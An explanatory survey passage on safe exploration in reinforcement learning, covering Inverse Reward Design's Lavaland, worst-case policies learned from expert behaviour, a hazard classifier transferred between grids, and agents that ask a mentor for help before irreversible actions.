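A robot may also arrive with instructions written for a different environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a grid world called Lavaland. A designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, so the designer doesn't think to penalise lava. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava.

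If the robot takes its written reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. Let *w* be the true values of the terrain types and *v* the values that the designer wrote down. The robot assumes that

P(*v* | *w*) ∝ exp(β · *U*),

where *U* is the true reward the robot would expect to earn on the *training* map by following *v*, and β sets how competent it takes the designer to be. Every possible value for lava produces the same behaviour on a map without lava. The robot therefore becomes more certain about dirt and grass but learns nothing about lava.

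The robot then draws a sample of possible values and plans for the worst of them in each cell. Suppose the sampled values for lava range from −10 to 10 and average 0, and each move loses 1 point. A robot planning for the average would cross a lava cell to save two moves, but one planning for the worst case counts the cell as a loss of 10 points and takes any detour of fewer than ten extra moves. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the sampled values.

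Robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 numbers per cell that depended on the terrain. It still avoided the lava when the written reward used those numbers directly. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the labels removed the evidence that lava was a new terrain, and the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

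In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) used an expert's behaviour instead of a written reward. Their agent considers every reward function under which the expert did nearly as well as possible, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those functions.

An agent that chooses the route with the best worst case may not copy the expert. Suppose the expert takes a top route worth 100 under one possible reward function and 70 under another, while a bottom route is worth 90 under both. If the agent assumes only that the expert's route is within 25 of the best one, both functions fit the expert's choice. The agent takes the bottom route because its worst case is 90, compared with 70 for the top route.

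In the main grid test, the expert crossed a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a 50-by-50 grid with a fifth type added. The agent avoided the fifth type completely and favoured the same familiar terrain as the expert. A comparison agent with a random value for the new terrain sometimes crossed that terrain.

A second test shows that more knowledge can make an agent less cautious. A cart had to balance a pole on a track with a marked block on either side of the centre. One expert had encountered only the left block and avoided it. An agent that learned from this expert alone avoided both blocks. When it also learned from an expert who had passed the right block without trouble, it began to use that side of the track.

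With these methods, a robot avoids unfamiliar terrain without finding out whether it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". The two corridors are equally unfamiliar, so a robot that plans for the worst case stays at the start if it is allowed to.

The true reward must also be among those the agent considers. If a robot sees terrain only as levels of red, green and blue, and assumes that value is a weighted sum of the three, there may be no weights that match what the designer wants. Huang and colleagues likewise require both grids to use the same set of features, so the agent must be able to represent the fifth terrain before encountering it.

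### Practising on another grid

An agent can learn to recognise danger where mistakes do no harm, instead of avoiding everything new. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) first let an agent explore a 10-by-10 grid for 4,000 episodes, where an obstacle moved up and down and collisions had no lasting consequences. From these episodes, they identified situations that could lead to a collision within two steps, and trained a classifier to recognise them from the agent's direction, the obstacle's direction and the distance between them. The classifier was right 92% of the time.

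The agent then had to learn its way around three new 15-by-15 grids, each with a moving obstacle and five blocked cells. Whenever the classifier detected danger, a fixed rule took over and moved the agent out of the obstacle's path or made it wait. The researchers compared this with ordinary trial and error, using the standard learning algorithms Q-learning and SARSA. Each setting had 20 runs of 2,000 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision.

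| Grid | Q-learning alone | Q-learning with classifier | SARSA alone | SARSA with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 2.7% |

The agents with the classifier also reached the goal more often in every grid. In the first grid, Q-learning's success rate rose from 68% to 86%. Caution didn't prevent learning here because the agent could wait for the obstacle to pass, which doesn't work with a fixed hazard such as a pit.

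These results show that knowledge of one kind of hazard can transfer to a new map, but it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the classifier, because the fixed rule could also make the agent do nothing, which the ordinary agents couldn't do. Even the best result, 0.9%, is about 18 collisions in 2,000 episodes, which might be acceptable for a cheap robot that bumps into boxes but not for a lone rover.

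Entezami and colleagues warn that the classifier makes mistakes, and that the practice grid must work in much the same way as the new one. All their obstacles moved vertically, so the classifier was not trained on obstacles that move sideways. If the agent met one, nothing in the method would alert it to this gap in training.

### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are final

An agent without a practice grid or a reliable belief can still learn from someone who knows what to do. In the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, an agent can ask a mentor at any step to show which action they would take, whereas Zhang and colleagues' robot asks what it may change.

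Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, which here means any irreparable harm. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these chances over all the steps, but the agent never observes the individual chances. As the number of steps *T* grows, its overall chance should approach the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor should approach zero.

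To ask less often, the agent has to reuse old answers. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · |*x* − *x*′|,

where μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action *a* in situation *x*, and *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action there. If *L* is 0.1 and the agent copies an answer from a situation at a distance of 0.2, it adds at most 0.02 to its risk.

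Even with this assumption and a perfectly safe mentor, the agent may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the possible situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a tiny risk, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. With *L* equal to 1, the wrong action has an average risk of 0.0025%. If the agent asks 1,000 questions, it must guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is about one in 77,000. Plaut and colleagues prove that this can happen to any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero.

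The agent therefore needs a mentor whose behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. It must know a class of rules that includes the mentor's, and the class must not be too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a rule for every combination of answers. Rules of the form "turn back if the slope is steeper than *x*" have a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule turns back on a gentle slope and continues on a steeper one. In the 10,000 sections, the mentor's answers can form any combination, so the VC dimension is 10,000, and it grows with the number of sections.

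A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations the agent meets are not too concentrated in a few places. Otherwise, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Plaut and colleagues prove that under either condition, the agent can approach the mentor's level of safety while asking the mentor less and less often.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result to agents that must also earn rewards in an MDP with irreversible moves and no resets.

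1. It picks an action by a weighted random choice among the candidate rules.
2. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If even this one is too different, the agent asks again and does what the mentor does.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action it picked. It also asks at random on some of these familiar steps, so that it can give more weight to the rules that agree with the mentor.

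The weights make mistakes rare, and the similarity test limits the harm each mistake can do. The paper proves that if an agent's added risk of catastrophe totals at most *R* over *T* steps, its reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (*T* + 1)*R*. Broadly, if the agent almost never makes an irreversible move the mentor would have avoided, it ends up in similar places to the mentor and earns a similar reward.

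The lost reward and the number of questions both grow roughly as

*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)),

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Both therefore approach zero as a share of the steps, but very slowly. With two dimensions, halving that share takes 64 times as many steps. With ten, it takes over four million times as many. In two dimensions and over a million steps, the agent asks on about 10% of familiar steps, in addition to asking in unfamiliar situations.

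Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computing, and it assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world and measures similarity perfectly. The mentor also has to follow one fixed rule and answer before the agent acts. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of earlier examples could greatly reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

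The mentor can be imperfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. But Kosoy's 2019 algorithm can eventually outperform its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The algorithm also assumes a finite number of states and possible worlds.

The agent's measure of similarity has to separate situations that call for different actions. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 millimetres, a good measure would rate the spots as very different. If a robot's sensors can't distinguish a newly sown patch of lawn from a bare patch that the mentor has crossed, the robot will treat the sown patch as familiar and may drive over it without asking.
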